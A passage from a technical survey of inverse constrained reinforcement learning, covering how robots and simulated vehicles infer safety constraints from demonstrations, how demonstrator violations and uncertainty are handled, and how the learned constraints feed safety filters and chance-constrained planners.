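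Separating tastes probably explains little of that gain. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with a single type on the same mixed data, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The water result also has the ambiguity described in the previous section. Water was one of the terrain features, and the learned rewards gave it a negative weight for both types, so a strong enough dislike of water would explain why everyone avoided it, even without a prohibition. MOCI also requires the number of types in advance and handles only hard constraints.

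### Is a separate constraint worth the trouble?

The game of Kim and colleagues has three nested problems, because it adjusts a policy, a multiplier and a cost function. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that the multiplier is unnecessary. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2.5 has the same effect on the policy as a cost of 2.5 with no multiplier. If the class of cost functions contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its members, the learner can find the scaled cost directly:

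$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c).$$

This is ordinary IRL with the known reward subtracted. A network with output limited to between 0 and 1, like that of Anwar and colleagues, doesn't meet the condition, and neither do the compact classes that Kim and colleagues need for their guarantees. Hugessen and colleagues reply that deep networks seldom satisfy the assumptions behind those guarantees anyway.

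They also suggested that ICRL may have looked better than IRL in earlier comparisons because ICRL implementations included helpful extra features. They added some of the same features to plain IRL. Their modified version keeps separate value estimates for reward and cost, discourages positive costs on the expert's own steps, and periodically resets the last layer of the policy network, which otherwise tends to retain what it learned before the costs had formed. They report that IRL with such changes did as well as or better than ICRL on a set of simulated control tasks designed for constraint inference.

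The case for learning a separate constraint depends on how well it works when the task changes. In the 2025 comparison by Yue and colleagues, described in the previous section, a learned penalty needed fewer samples than an explicit cost function but no longer kept the agent safe when the reward at the goal increased. Lindner and colleagues independently found the same weakness when they tested three ways of learning a penalty with IRL. None was safe in the gridworlds, including one that was given every demonstrator's reward. In the driving simulator, cars using the learned penalties mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Their violations rose sharply under a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

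Tuning cannot fix this. For the previous section's capped expert without the entropy bonus, the penalty has to equal the reward gap exactly, so a task with a gap of 2 and a task with a gap of 3 need different penalties. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that two tasks with the same constraint may have no single penalty that works for both. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each task its own multiplier, which can be 2 in one task and 3 in the other while the cost function stays the same.

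The two sides are therefore less opposed than they seem. Hugessen and colleagues' equivalence applies to training on one reward, where the cost can absorb a single multiplier. Their method still produces a cost network separate from the reward, so a designer could give that network a new multiplier and a budget for each new task. The evidence is a reason to avoid reusing the penalty at its original size, but IRL may still be a good way to learn it.

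### The wall and the braking distance

So far the main danger has been a change of reward. A change of dynamics causes a different problem, because ICRL recovers the backward reachable tube (the states from which failure is unavoidable) rather than the failure set, as Qadri and colleagues showed in the work described in the previous section. The tube depends on the dynamics. If failure means hitting a wall, for example, a car's brakes don't affect the failure set, but they do affect the tube, which contains every car closer to the wall than $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking rate.

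The car in the earlier example braked at 5 m/s² and needed 40 meters to stop from 20 m/s. If every expert drives the same kind of car, the learned constraint still depends on that braking limit, even with demonstrations of more tasks. The added demonstrations remove false prohibitions outside the tube, but safe drivers never enter the tube, so they can't show that a state inside it was not itself forbidden.

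The learned constraint is too strict for a car that brakes at 10 m/s², and in a cramped environment it might rule out every route.

A car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 meters to stop from 20 m/s. With 50 meters left at that speed, it can no longer stop in time, though the learned constraint still permits its state. It will slow down early enough to avoid the forbidden states if it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, but it will crash if it checks only whether its current state is permitted.

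Qadri and colleagues conclude that planning with a constraint from a moderately agile system also makes a clumsier one overcautious. That doesn't follow if, as they assume, the clumsier system's tube contains the more agile system's. A clumsier car that avoids the wall forever never enters its own tube, so it never enters the smaller tube inside it either. The constraint therefore rules out nothing that the car could safely do.

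They tested the theory on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, with strong controls in one version and weak controls in the other. For each version, they ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 tasks and computed the true tube with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, though the match was imperfect in places the experts seldom visited. The weaker car had the larger tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may be why earlier studies, many of them with agile robots, seemed to recover the failure set itself.

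To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning one constraint for each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the three cars, the result would be the tube of the car with the best brakes, and adding cars with worse brakes wouldn't change it. They also suggest letting the constraint depend only on features that don't involve the dynamics. If it can depend on the distance to the wall but not on speed, a driver who parks right in front of the wall shows that every distance is allowed, and only the wall itself remains forbidden.

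### Safety filters built from learned constraints

For keeping one particular machine safe, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A safety filter lets some other controller drive and changes its commands only when necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $B(x)$ of the state that is positive in the region to be kept safe. In each state, the filter picks the control $u$ closest to the requested one that satisfies

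$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. As the system approaches the edge, $B$ may fall more and more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², the distance to the wall minus $v^2/10$ is a suitable $B$. At the edge of the tube, full braking keeps $B$ at zero. The distance alone would not work, because it is still positive when the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and certain to crash.

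*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, October 2025) uses this result to train barrier functions without anyone specifying the failure set. The method needs the equations of motion, safe demonstrations and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. It uses a variation of Kim and colleagues' game to train a constraint network that distinguishes the experts' states from those of the filtered controller. The network then labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns $B$ from the labels. The table compares the results on four simulated systems with those of a barrier function trained on true labels.

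| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 81% | 86% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with limited steering | 1.8% | 0.3% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17% | 1.5% | 77% | 98% |

The learned labels work nearly as well as the true ones on the simpler systems but much worse on the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor gap comes from training $B$ only once, at the end, as a shortcut. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9%. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations crashed the quadrotor in 66% and 75% of runs.

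Yang and Sibai's constraint also ruled out open space far from the obstacle, because no expert had gone there. It would rule out even more if the experts departed from the reference controller for reasons other than safety. The results are sensitive to the score at which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set this threshold separately for each of the four systems, at values from 0.3 to 0.6.

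In all four tests, the expert and the filtered controller operated the same system. If the expert's car braked at 10 m/s² and the robot's at 5 m/s², the network could learn to label being 30 meters from an obstacle at 20 m/s as safe, although the robot would need 40 meters to stop. A filter trained on that label could let the robot enter a state where no control input can prevent a collision.

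## What if the demonstrator sometimes breaks the rule?

Most of the methods so far assume that demonstrators never break the rule, but even careful people occasionally do. Suppose one lane of a highway is hazardous but faster, and a driver avoids it on nine trips and uses it on the tenth. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates, so it can no longer forbid the lane, however many later trips avoid it. An agent that relied on this result would use the lane on every trip to save time.

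Yet the other nine trips are strong evidence that something discouraged her from using the lane. If the lane is worth one extra point of reward and she is free to use it, the exponential model predicts that she takes it 73% of the time. At that rate, the chance that she uses it at most once in ten trips is about 1 in 18,000. Hard-constraint inference can't use this evidence, because its only hypotheses are a rule that nobody ever breaks and no rule at all.

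### One trip in ten

A soft constraint can describe what she did if each trip in the lane has a cost of 1 and the budget is an expected cost of 0.1 per trip. The lane always saves time, so a driver who wants to save time will take it as often as the budget allows, which is one trip in ten. Ten trips give only a rough estimate of that budget. A driver who takes the lane on a third of her trips would still have a 10% chance of taking it at most once in ten trips, and a driver who takes it on one trip in a hundred would have about the same chance of taking it at least once.

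A cost of 10 with a budget of 1 fits the ten trips equally well. Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number leaves the permitted policies unchanged, so we can learn only their ratio from the demonstrations. The scale doesn't matter as long as each cost is used with its own budget. But if someone combined the cost of 1 with the budget of 1, using the lane would be permitted on every trip.

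Researchers fix the scale of the cost by convention. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) sets the budget in advance and learns the cost. Anwar and colleagues cap the cost of a step at 1 and keep the budget near zero. If the budget were exactly zero, the scale would not matter, because any positive cost would forbid the lane. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses no budget and measures the cost in units of the known reward.

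### Raising the cost until the learner matches the expert

Gaurav and colleagues alternate between two steps. As before, $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. Policy optimization finds the best policy within the budget and adds it to a growing set $\Pi$. Constraint adjustment then looks for a cost function that makes even the cheapest policy in $\Pi$ as expensive as possible, while the expert stays within the budget:

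$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\varepsilon .$$

In the driver example, with a budget of 0.1 and no initial costs, the first policy uses the lane on every trip. Constraint adjustment then raises the cost of the lane until the driver's own average cost reaches the budget. She uses the lane on a tenth of her trips, so the cost rises to 1. The next policy can then use the lane on at most a tenth of its trips, the same share as hers. With a budget of 1, the cost would have risen to 10.

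Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's, provided that rewards are never negative, the number of policies is finite, and no other policy earns exactly what hers does. Their proof also shows why matching her behavior is not enough to recover her constraint. It uses the cost function

$$\hat c(s,a)=\frac{\varepsilon\, r(s,a)}{J(\pi_E,r)},$$

which is the reward rescaled so that the expert's total cost is exactly $\varepsilon$. Under this cost function, no permitted policy can earn more than she did, so her policy is the best one allowed. A learner could therefore reproduce her behavior perfectly with a cost function that has nothing to do with safety.

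The practical algorithm replaces the minimum over $\Pi$ with a weighted average, which gives up the convergence guarantee. Policies and trajectories that look unlike the expert's get more weight, so that training is less likely to raise and lower the cost of the same steps at once. In place of a Lagrange multiplier, which oscillated in a test on a grid, Gaurav and colleagues minimize

$$-J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)+15\,\max\big(0,\;J(\pi_E,c)-\varepsilon\big),$$

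where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the weighted mixture of earlier policies.

### Grids, robots and German highways

Gaurav and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated tasks with 50 expert trajectories each. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true cost functions, averaged over five runs. Anwar and colleagues also used the same imitation method for comparison.

| Task | Budget | Gaurav and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | Adapted imitation method |
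|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 7-by-7 grid | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Second 7-by-7 grid | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cart balancing a pole, must stay to the right | 50 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cart balancing a pole, must not move outward near the edges | 30 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Four-legged robot | 5 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Running robot | 15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The soft method had the lowest errors on every task, though Gaurav and colleagues note that Anwar's method may have needed more tuning. A better cost function didn't always lead to better behavior. On the running robot, the policies from Anwar's method were closer to the expert's on average, although the results varied a lot between runs.

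Gaurav and colleagues chose the budget of 0.99 in the two grids to rule out any cell with a cost of 1, not to test tolerance. This works only for policies that always take the same route, because a policy that randomizes could enter one such cell in 99% of its runs. The carts more clearly need a soft constraint, since they may start in a costly position and can only leave it by incurring some cost.

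The designer's choice of budget affects the result. Fixing the budget would lose nothing if the cost could adjust to it freely, but the network that represents the cost only outputs values between 0 and 1, so it cannot make a single step cost 10. If the driver's cost were capped in this way, a budget of 1 would allow her to use the lane on every trip, whatever cost was learned. In the grids, higher budgets of 2.99 and 5.99 led the learner to assign high costs to more cells and increased its error. For the carts and robots, Gaurav and colleagues chose the budget by trying two values.

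From recordings of about 100 real trajectories on a German highway, the algorithm also learned how the required gap to the car ahead grows with speed. The gap, measured between the centers of the cars, was roughly 60 to 80 meters at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 meters near 40 m/s. The other two methods gave 160 to 180 meters at the higher speed and assigned high costs to more of the situations in which people had actually driven. Nobody knows the true constraint, so the results can only be checked against what the recorded drivers did.

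A second dataset had about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. The learned constraint mostly forbade moving away from the target lane. This is reasonable, but it describes how to complete a lane change more than how to do so safely.

### When the average hides the bad trips

The same average cost can come from very different risks. A cost of 1 on one trip in ten and a cost of 100 on one trip in a thousand both average 0.1 per trip. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) extends the method to probabilistic constraints, which limit the probability that a trip's total cost exceeds a threshold.

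An expected-cost budget already implies a weak limit of this kind. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\text{total cost}\ge k)\le \varepsilon/k .$$

With a budget of 0.1, at most one trip in ten can have a cost of 1 or more, and at most one in a thousand can have a cost of 100 or more. A probabilistic constraint lets the designer set a stricter limit directly. The thesis also addresses tasks where the constraint depends on only a few of the many features the learner observes. It selects the relevant features with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution.

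### Trading the rule against the goal

Glazier and colleagues assume that the driver weighs the rule against the goal each time, rather than trying to stay within a budget. They subtract a penalty for each state, action or feature from the known reward, and choose the penalties that make the demonstrations most probable under the maximum causal entropy model. If the lane is worth 1 point and she takes it 10% of the time, the odds of 1 to 9 correspond to a net loss of $\log 9\approx 2.2$, so the penalty must be 3.2.

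A fixed penalty stops matching a budget when the reward changes, as with the capped expert earlier. If the lane becomes worth 3 points, the driver with the penalty takes it 45% of the time.

To decide whether a penalty reflects a real constraint, Glazier and colleagues convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $w$ is the penalty and $\sigma$ measures how much rewards vary with and without the learned penalties. They describe the score as a probability, but a penalty of zero still gets 0.27, so it is more useful for ranking candidates. With a threshold of 0.6, the method selected fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's when demonstrations were scarce, and about as many when they were plentiful.

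Further tests used random grids where 10% of actions failed and produced a random move. Both false and missed constraints became rarer with more demonstrations. However, the constraints were nearly hard. The penalty was 50 points for breaking a constraint and 4 for an ordinary step, so an efficient agent would take up to twelve extra steps to avoid a violation. Most violations in such data were probably accidents caused by failed actions rather than deliberate trade-offs.

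Glazier and colleagues then asked how an agent should combine a policy that pursues only the goal with one that also respects the learned penalties. One option is to average the two policies' action probabilities. Another comes from multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person attends to one consideration at a time, switching at random, and gradually builds a preference.

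Suppose a driver in an emergency can keep to the speed limit, exceed it slightly, or drive as fast as possible. The goal policy gives these options probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies leaves the middle option at 1/3, so it can never be more likely than both of the others. People often prefer a compromise like this, and decision field theory can reproduce that preference.

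On 100 random grids, the psychological model produced shorter paths, lower penalties and fewer violations than averaging. The demonstrations came from a simulated optimal policy and no people took part, so these results don't show that the model's trade-offs are human-like. The optimal policy had already weighed the reward against the penalties. Both ways of combining policies resembled the demonstrations most when nearly all the weight was on the policy with the learned penalties.

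### Cars and trucks in one recording

Sometimes a demonstrator seems to break a rule only because the learner has pooled people who follow different rules. If cars keep at least 20 meters from the vehicle ahead and trucks keep at least 40, one hard constraint learned from both can require only 20 meters, which is too little for a truck. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, try to separate the groups when the recordings aren't labeled by group.

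Qiao and colleagues' method repeats three steps. First, it estimates how often each type of demonstrator visits each state-action pair (the type's occupancy measure) and assigns every trajectory to the type that makes it most probable. Second, it learns a separate constraint for each type. Third, it trains a policy for each type, with a bonus for visiting the situations most characteristic of that type. The method classifies whole trajectories because different types may behave identically at many moments. A truck and a car behave much the same on an empty road, but their occupancy measures over a whole trip differ if their policies do.

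They tested the method on four simulated robots. Each robot came in two types, which had to stay out of opposite ends of the track. The table shows the share of runs that broke the constraint, for the first and second type.

| Robot | One constraint for both types | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Four-legged robot | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
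| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Separate constraints helped on all four tasks, but the swimmer and the walker still often broke theirs. On two tasks, the method also recovered after Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% of the trajectories in the first round. In a preliminary test with highway data, the learned policy for one type always stayed more than 20 meters away, and the policy for the other mostly stayed more than 40 meters away.

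Qiao and colleagues' method attributes every difference between types to their constraints. Shah and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, instead assumes that everyone obeys the same constraints but has different preferences. If one robot always runs forward and another always runs backward, either explanation could fit, and which one we get depends on the method we choose. Qiao and colleagues also assume that each demonstrator always obeys the rule for her type, so a single lapse can cause the same problem as before.

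### Allowance, mistake or exemption

The driver who used the hazardous lane may have been allowed limited use of it, made a mistake, or been exempt from the rule, as an ambulance driver would be. A learner can model limited use with a positive budget, and a mistake with a hard constraint plus a small chance on each trip that the driver breaks it unintentionally. An exemption requires separate constraints for different people.

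If we know only that 10 out of 100 trips used the lane, all three explanations fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Knowing who drove each trip would help. Suppose ten drivers made ten trips each. If violations fell on trips at random, the chance that one driver made all ten of them would be less than one in a trillion. A driver who used the lane on every trip, while nobody else did, is probably exempt, or at least doesn't consider herself bound by the rule.

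It would also help to know what each driver stood to gain. Suppose 20 of the 100 trips ran into a traffic jam, where the lane saved far more time. The chance that random mistakes would all fall on those 20 trips is about 1 in 94 million, but a driver with a limited allowance would use it on those trips. The same pattern could have other explanations. Drivers may make more mistakes when they are stuck and in a hurry, or the rule may permit the lane in some jams for a reason that the data omit.

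Gaurav and colleagues present soft constraints partly as a way to handle violations in expert demonstrations. They also expect that, if the expert was suboptimal, their method would learn a different constraint under which her behavior is optimal. If the driver's tenth trip was a mistake, the learner would treat a 10% error rate as permission to use the lane 10% of the time. An agent that maximizes reward would then use the lane deliberately, wherever it gains the most.

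A designer who suspects mistakes can keep the learned cost but give the agent a much smaller budget than the demonstrator appeared to have. With a cost of 1 and a budget of 0.001, the agent can use the lane on at most one trip in a thousand. Someone still has to judge that the tenth trip was a mistake, unless the recording marks it as a failure.

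## How should an agent plan when it is unsure of the constraint?

When several constraints fit the same demonstrations, a learner can keep them all, assign each a probability, and let the planner decide how much risk to take. A learner that reports only one constraint gives the planner the same answer whether the evidence for it was strong or weak.

### From one constraint to a probability for each

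In the three-route example, suppose we already know that A is forbidden, so the only open question is C. If C is forbidden too, all ten travelers must take B. If C is open, the chance that all ten take B is 0.044. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds we held beforehand by the ratio of these two numbers, which is about 23:

$$\frac{P(\text{C forbidden}\mid \text{ten trips})}{P(\text{C open}\mid \text{ten trips})}=\frac{1}{0.044}\times\frac{P(\text{C forbidden})}{P(\text{C open})}.$$

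If the prior probability that C is forbidden is 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 23 and the probability becomes 0.96. If the prior is 0.1, the probability becomes 0.72. After a single traveler, the two probabilities would be only 0.58 and 0.13, but Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 would already forbid C.

Now suppose B is closed, and the agent must take C or stay at home. If it tolerates a 5% chance of breaking the rule, it stays at home under either prior, and would take C only if the prior were below about 0.2%. If the rule is minor and the designer sets the tolerance at 80%, the agent takes C when the probability that C breaks the rule is 0.72 and stays at home when it is 0.96.

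The factor of 23 also depends on how careless we think the travelers are. If each point of reward counts twice as much for them, the factor falls to 3.6, and the two probabilities become 0.78 and 0.28. If they always take the best permitted route, their avoiding C is no evidence, because they would have taken B anyway. A posterior probability can therefore be wrong if either the prior or the model of behavior is wrong.

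### Sampling sets of constraints

A grid of 81 cells has far too many possible constraint sets to compute a probability for each. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use Monte Carlo methods to sample from the posterior distribution.

A simple sampler of this kind starts with some constraint set and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as forbidding one more cell. It computes the product of the prior and the likelihood before and after the change. If the product rises, the sampler accepts the change. If the product falls, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. For route C with a prior of 0.1, closing the route raises the product by a factor of 2.5, so the sampler always accepts a proposal to close it and accepts a proposal to reopen it 39% of the time. In the long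 run, C is closed in 72% of the samples, which is the posterior probability we calculated.

The samples also preserve the dependence between cells. Suppose the demonstrations show that exactly one of two neighboring cells is forbidden, but not which, so each is forbidden with probability 0.5. A learner that stored only those two probabilities might treat the cells as independent and estimate a 75% risk that a path through both enters a forbidden cell. The samples give the correct risk of 100%, because every sampled set contains one of the two cells.

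Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. Their method can also learn from parts of trajectories or from unconnected state-action pairs. It requires a lot of computation because every proposed constraint changes how the demonstrators would behave, so the sampler has to work out a new policy each time. The thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to reduce this computation. The first infers constraints region by region and then combines them. The second uses people's rankings of groups of demonstrations and needs no new policy at each step.

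### Ignorance and chance

The 28% chance that C is open reflects ignorance, and watching more travelers would change it. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more observation would not remove, as on a slippery road where one steering command in ten goes wrong however many drivers the agent has watched. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) handles the two with separate tools.

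To account for chance in outcomes, Xu and Liu change the budget condition. The usual condition limits the average cost, but theirs can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose a trip has a cost of 10 one time in twenty and no cost otherwise. Its average cost is 0.5, but the average over the worst quarter of trips is 2. With a budget of 1, the agent may make the trip under the usual condition but not under the CVaR condition. Xu and Liu argue that human experts are often averse to risk, so an agent that considers only averages can't reproduce the experts' behavior.

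For ignorance, they measure how much a network disagrees with itself. They run the constraint network several times, each time with a random part of it switched off. If half the runs put the chance that a trajectory is permitted at 90% and half put it at 10%, the network doesn't know. If every run says 50%, they agree that it is a toss-up. Write $p_m$ for the answer of run $m$, $\bar p$ for the average answer and $H$ for entropy. The measure is

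$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),$$

which is 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

To reduce this ignorance, Xu and Liu train a generator to produce trajectories that resemble the recorded ones, and add these to the constraint network's training data. On a grid, this corrected some cells that the network had wrongly marked as forbidden. But nobody traveled the generated routes. The method labels them as permitted because the generator was trained on the expert's data, which doesn't show whether a new cell on a route is forbidden. The network may therefore become more confident without any new evidence about the constraint.

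The full method did well on three small grids where the environment replaced 1% of the agent's actions with random ones. The table gives the share of runs that violated the true constraint and the reward collected before any violation.

| Method | Violations on grids 1, 2 and 3 | Reward on grids 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | 53%, 33%, 63% | 0.24, 0.53, 0.03 |
| Adapted imitation method | 43%, 29%, 78% | 0.03, 0.11, 0.00 |
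| Classifier without a likelihood model | 33%, 19%, 58% | 0.45, 0.72, 0.13 |
| Variational method (approximate posterior) | 35%, 33%, 45% | 0.54, 0.31, 0.05 |
| Xu and Liu | 13%, 9%, 34% | 0.65, 0.68, 0.36 |

When only one action in a thousand was random, Xu and Liu's method still broke the constraint in 38% of runs on the third grid. Only about 3% of 30-step runs would contain a random action, so most of the violations must come from errors in the learned constraint or the policy.

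In another test, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint, leaving chance as the only source of uncertainty. Limiting the worst quarter of outcomes usually led to fewer violations than limiting the average, but it sometimes made the agent too cautious to pursue the reward efficiently. They acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis.

### A constraint at a requested confidence level

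A designer may prefer a single constraint to a whole distribution of them. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

Subramanian and colleagues suppose that some fraction of people would judge a given trajectory safe, and model the learner's uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution, which behaves like a tally of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. Earlier Bayesian methods used the mean of the distribution. Tallies of 8 to 0 and 89 to 9 both give a mean of 0.9, although the second has far more evidence. At 90% confidence, Subramanian and colleagues instead use the tenth percentile, the value that the true fraction exceeds with probability 0.9. This percentile is 0.77 for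 the small tally and 0.86 for the large one, so a lack of data makes the constraint stricter.

The votes come from a network, however, which compares the trajectory with each of the expert's and is trained to make the demonstrations probable. The training objective depends on the tally only through the percentile, so a flexible enough network could adjust its tallies until the percentile was the same at every confidence level. One limit on this is the network's design, which lets each expert trajectory add at most one vote to either side. The requested 90% confidence therefore needs testing, because it is not guaranteed in the way that the inner approximations from optimal demonstrations were.

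Subramanian and colleagues tested this method on five simulated robots with noisy movements and two highway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% during training on every robot except the pendulum, where the other methods also failed. On a simulated walker with 150 demonstrations, they tried levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Raising the level reduced both violations and reward, and levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two.

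These results show that this setting controls how cautious the agent is, but they are only an indirect test of the setting's guarantee. A policy can obey the true rule even when the constraint is too loose, because it may have no reason to go where the constraint is wrong. A badly trained policy can also break a constraint that is strict enough.

The method can also help a designer decide whether she has enough demonstrations. She sets a confidence level and a target reward, and collects more demonstrations if the policy falls short. At 80% confidence, the walker got a higher reward with 300 demonstrations than with 100, while violations stayed below 20%. A shortfall may also mean that the true constraint makes the target unattainable, in which case more demonstrations won't help.

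### Limiting the chance of a violation

The most cautious planner avoids whatever any plausible constraint forbids. Chou and colleagues' guaranteed safe set works this way. It is useful when demonstrations rule out most candidate constraints, but under the exponential model they rarely do. Any route that nobody took might be forbidden, so an agent imitating the travelers could use only route B.

A less restrictive planner accepts a small probability $\delta$ of breaking the rule. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, do this for robots without assuming that obstacles have a known shape, such as a box. At each time step, a solver uses the KKT conditions to check whether the demonstration could be optimal without the unknown constraint. If it couldn't, the robot must be touching the constraint's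 boundary at that step. The same conditions often show which way the boundary faces, but not how steeply the constraint function $g$ rises beyond it.

These points and directions train a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. At any position, it gives a mean estimate of $g$ and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data. If the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the position has a 98% probability of being safe. If the standard deviation is 1, the probability falls to 84%.

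A trajectory needs more than a check of each position. If each of 30 positions is safe with probability 0.99, the whole path is safe with probability 0.74 if the errors are independent, but with probability close to 0.99 if they nearly always occur together. The Gaussian process also estimates how errors at different positions are related, so the planner can calculate the joint probability and require

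$$P\big(g(\kappa_1)\le 0,\;\dots,\;g(\kappa_K)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_K$ are the positions along the path. It builds a tree of possible paths and adds a branch only if the whole path from the root still meets this condition.

In two of the tests, with a simulated car and a quadrotor, the planner had to find paths that were safe with probability at least 0.9. All eleven paths shown satisfied the true constraint. Eleven paths are too few to confirm the 90% figure, since all eleven would be safe 9% of the time even if the true rate were 80%. The planner's probability is also correct only if the true constraint resembles a typical draw from the Gaussian process. The process used here favors smooth functions, and it produced ripples around the sharp edges of a box.

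A separate comparison shows the downside of caution more clearly. Chou and colleagues first classified positions by the mean alone, then counted a position as safe only if the mean was at least 2.33 standard deviations on the safe side, which corresponds to a 99% probability of being safe.

| Unknown constraint | Wrongly called safe, mean only | Wrongly called safe, 99% | Wrongly called unsafe, mean only | Wrongly called unsafe, 99% |
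|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cup | 0.004% | 0.000% | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Hills that a car must avoid | 1.74% | 0.04% | 0.42% | 66.3% |
| Tree in a quadrotor's way | 0.59% | 0.000% | 0.73% | 37.8% |
| Obstacle for a three-jointed arm | 1.40% | 0.003% | 0.66% | 73.5% |

For the car, the stricter rule nearly eliminated the dangerous errors but wrongly ruled out much of the map. If the goal lies in the part ruled out, the agent has no permitted plan. It can stop, like Lindner and colleagues' car at the intersection, or try to learn more about the constraint. Someone can also raise the tolerance.

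### Choosing what to ask

More of the same demonstrations may not help. If the agent needs to know about C, it could ask a traveler to make the trip while B is closed. If she uses C, the question is settled, assuming that she obeys the rules. (A later section covers asking people directly whether a state is safe.)

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice for robots, using the same kind of Gaussian process. Each round has four steps:

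1. Draw several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the process is least certain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them would press against the boundary near that point.
4. Collect the demonstrations and update the process.

The best start and goal depend on whether the obstacle bulges outward or curves inward there. Since this is unknown, the learner tries one start-goal pair for each case.

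With a simulated wheeled robot and three obstacles, the method classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of test positions correctly, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% when starts and goals were random. For a quadcopter, accuracy was 99.19% with the method and 94.23% with random starts and goals. Most of the gain was near the boundaries, where a planner that minimizes path length will often go. Qiu and colleagues also found fewer errors on a real seven-jointed arm, but they give no accuracy figure.

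The evidence is experimental, and there is no proof of how many demonstrations are enough. Asking for a demonstration also carries some risk, because the default settings require the process to assign most starts and goals only a 55% chance of being safe, and in one case 30%. In practice, a demonstrator would have to be free to refuse a request.

Yue and colleagues, in their 2024 work on exploration, consider an agent that chooses where to go itself, because it doesn't yet know how its environment responds to actions. They do provide guarantees. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities, $A$ the true advantages of actions over the expert's policy, and $\hat P$ and $\hat A$ the agent's estimates. For every cost function $c$ that fits the true problem, some $\hat c$ that fits the estimated problem satisfies

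$$|c-\hat c|\;\le\;\gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)\,V^c\big|+\big|A-\hat A\big|\,\zeta,$$

where $V^c$ is the expected future cost and $\zeta$ is a nonnegative scale factor. The resulting error in a policy's expected total cost is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in $c$, or ten times for a discount factor of 0.9.

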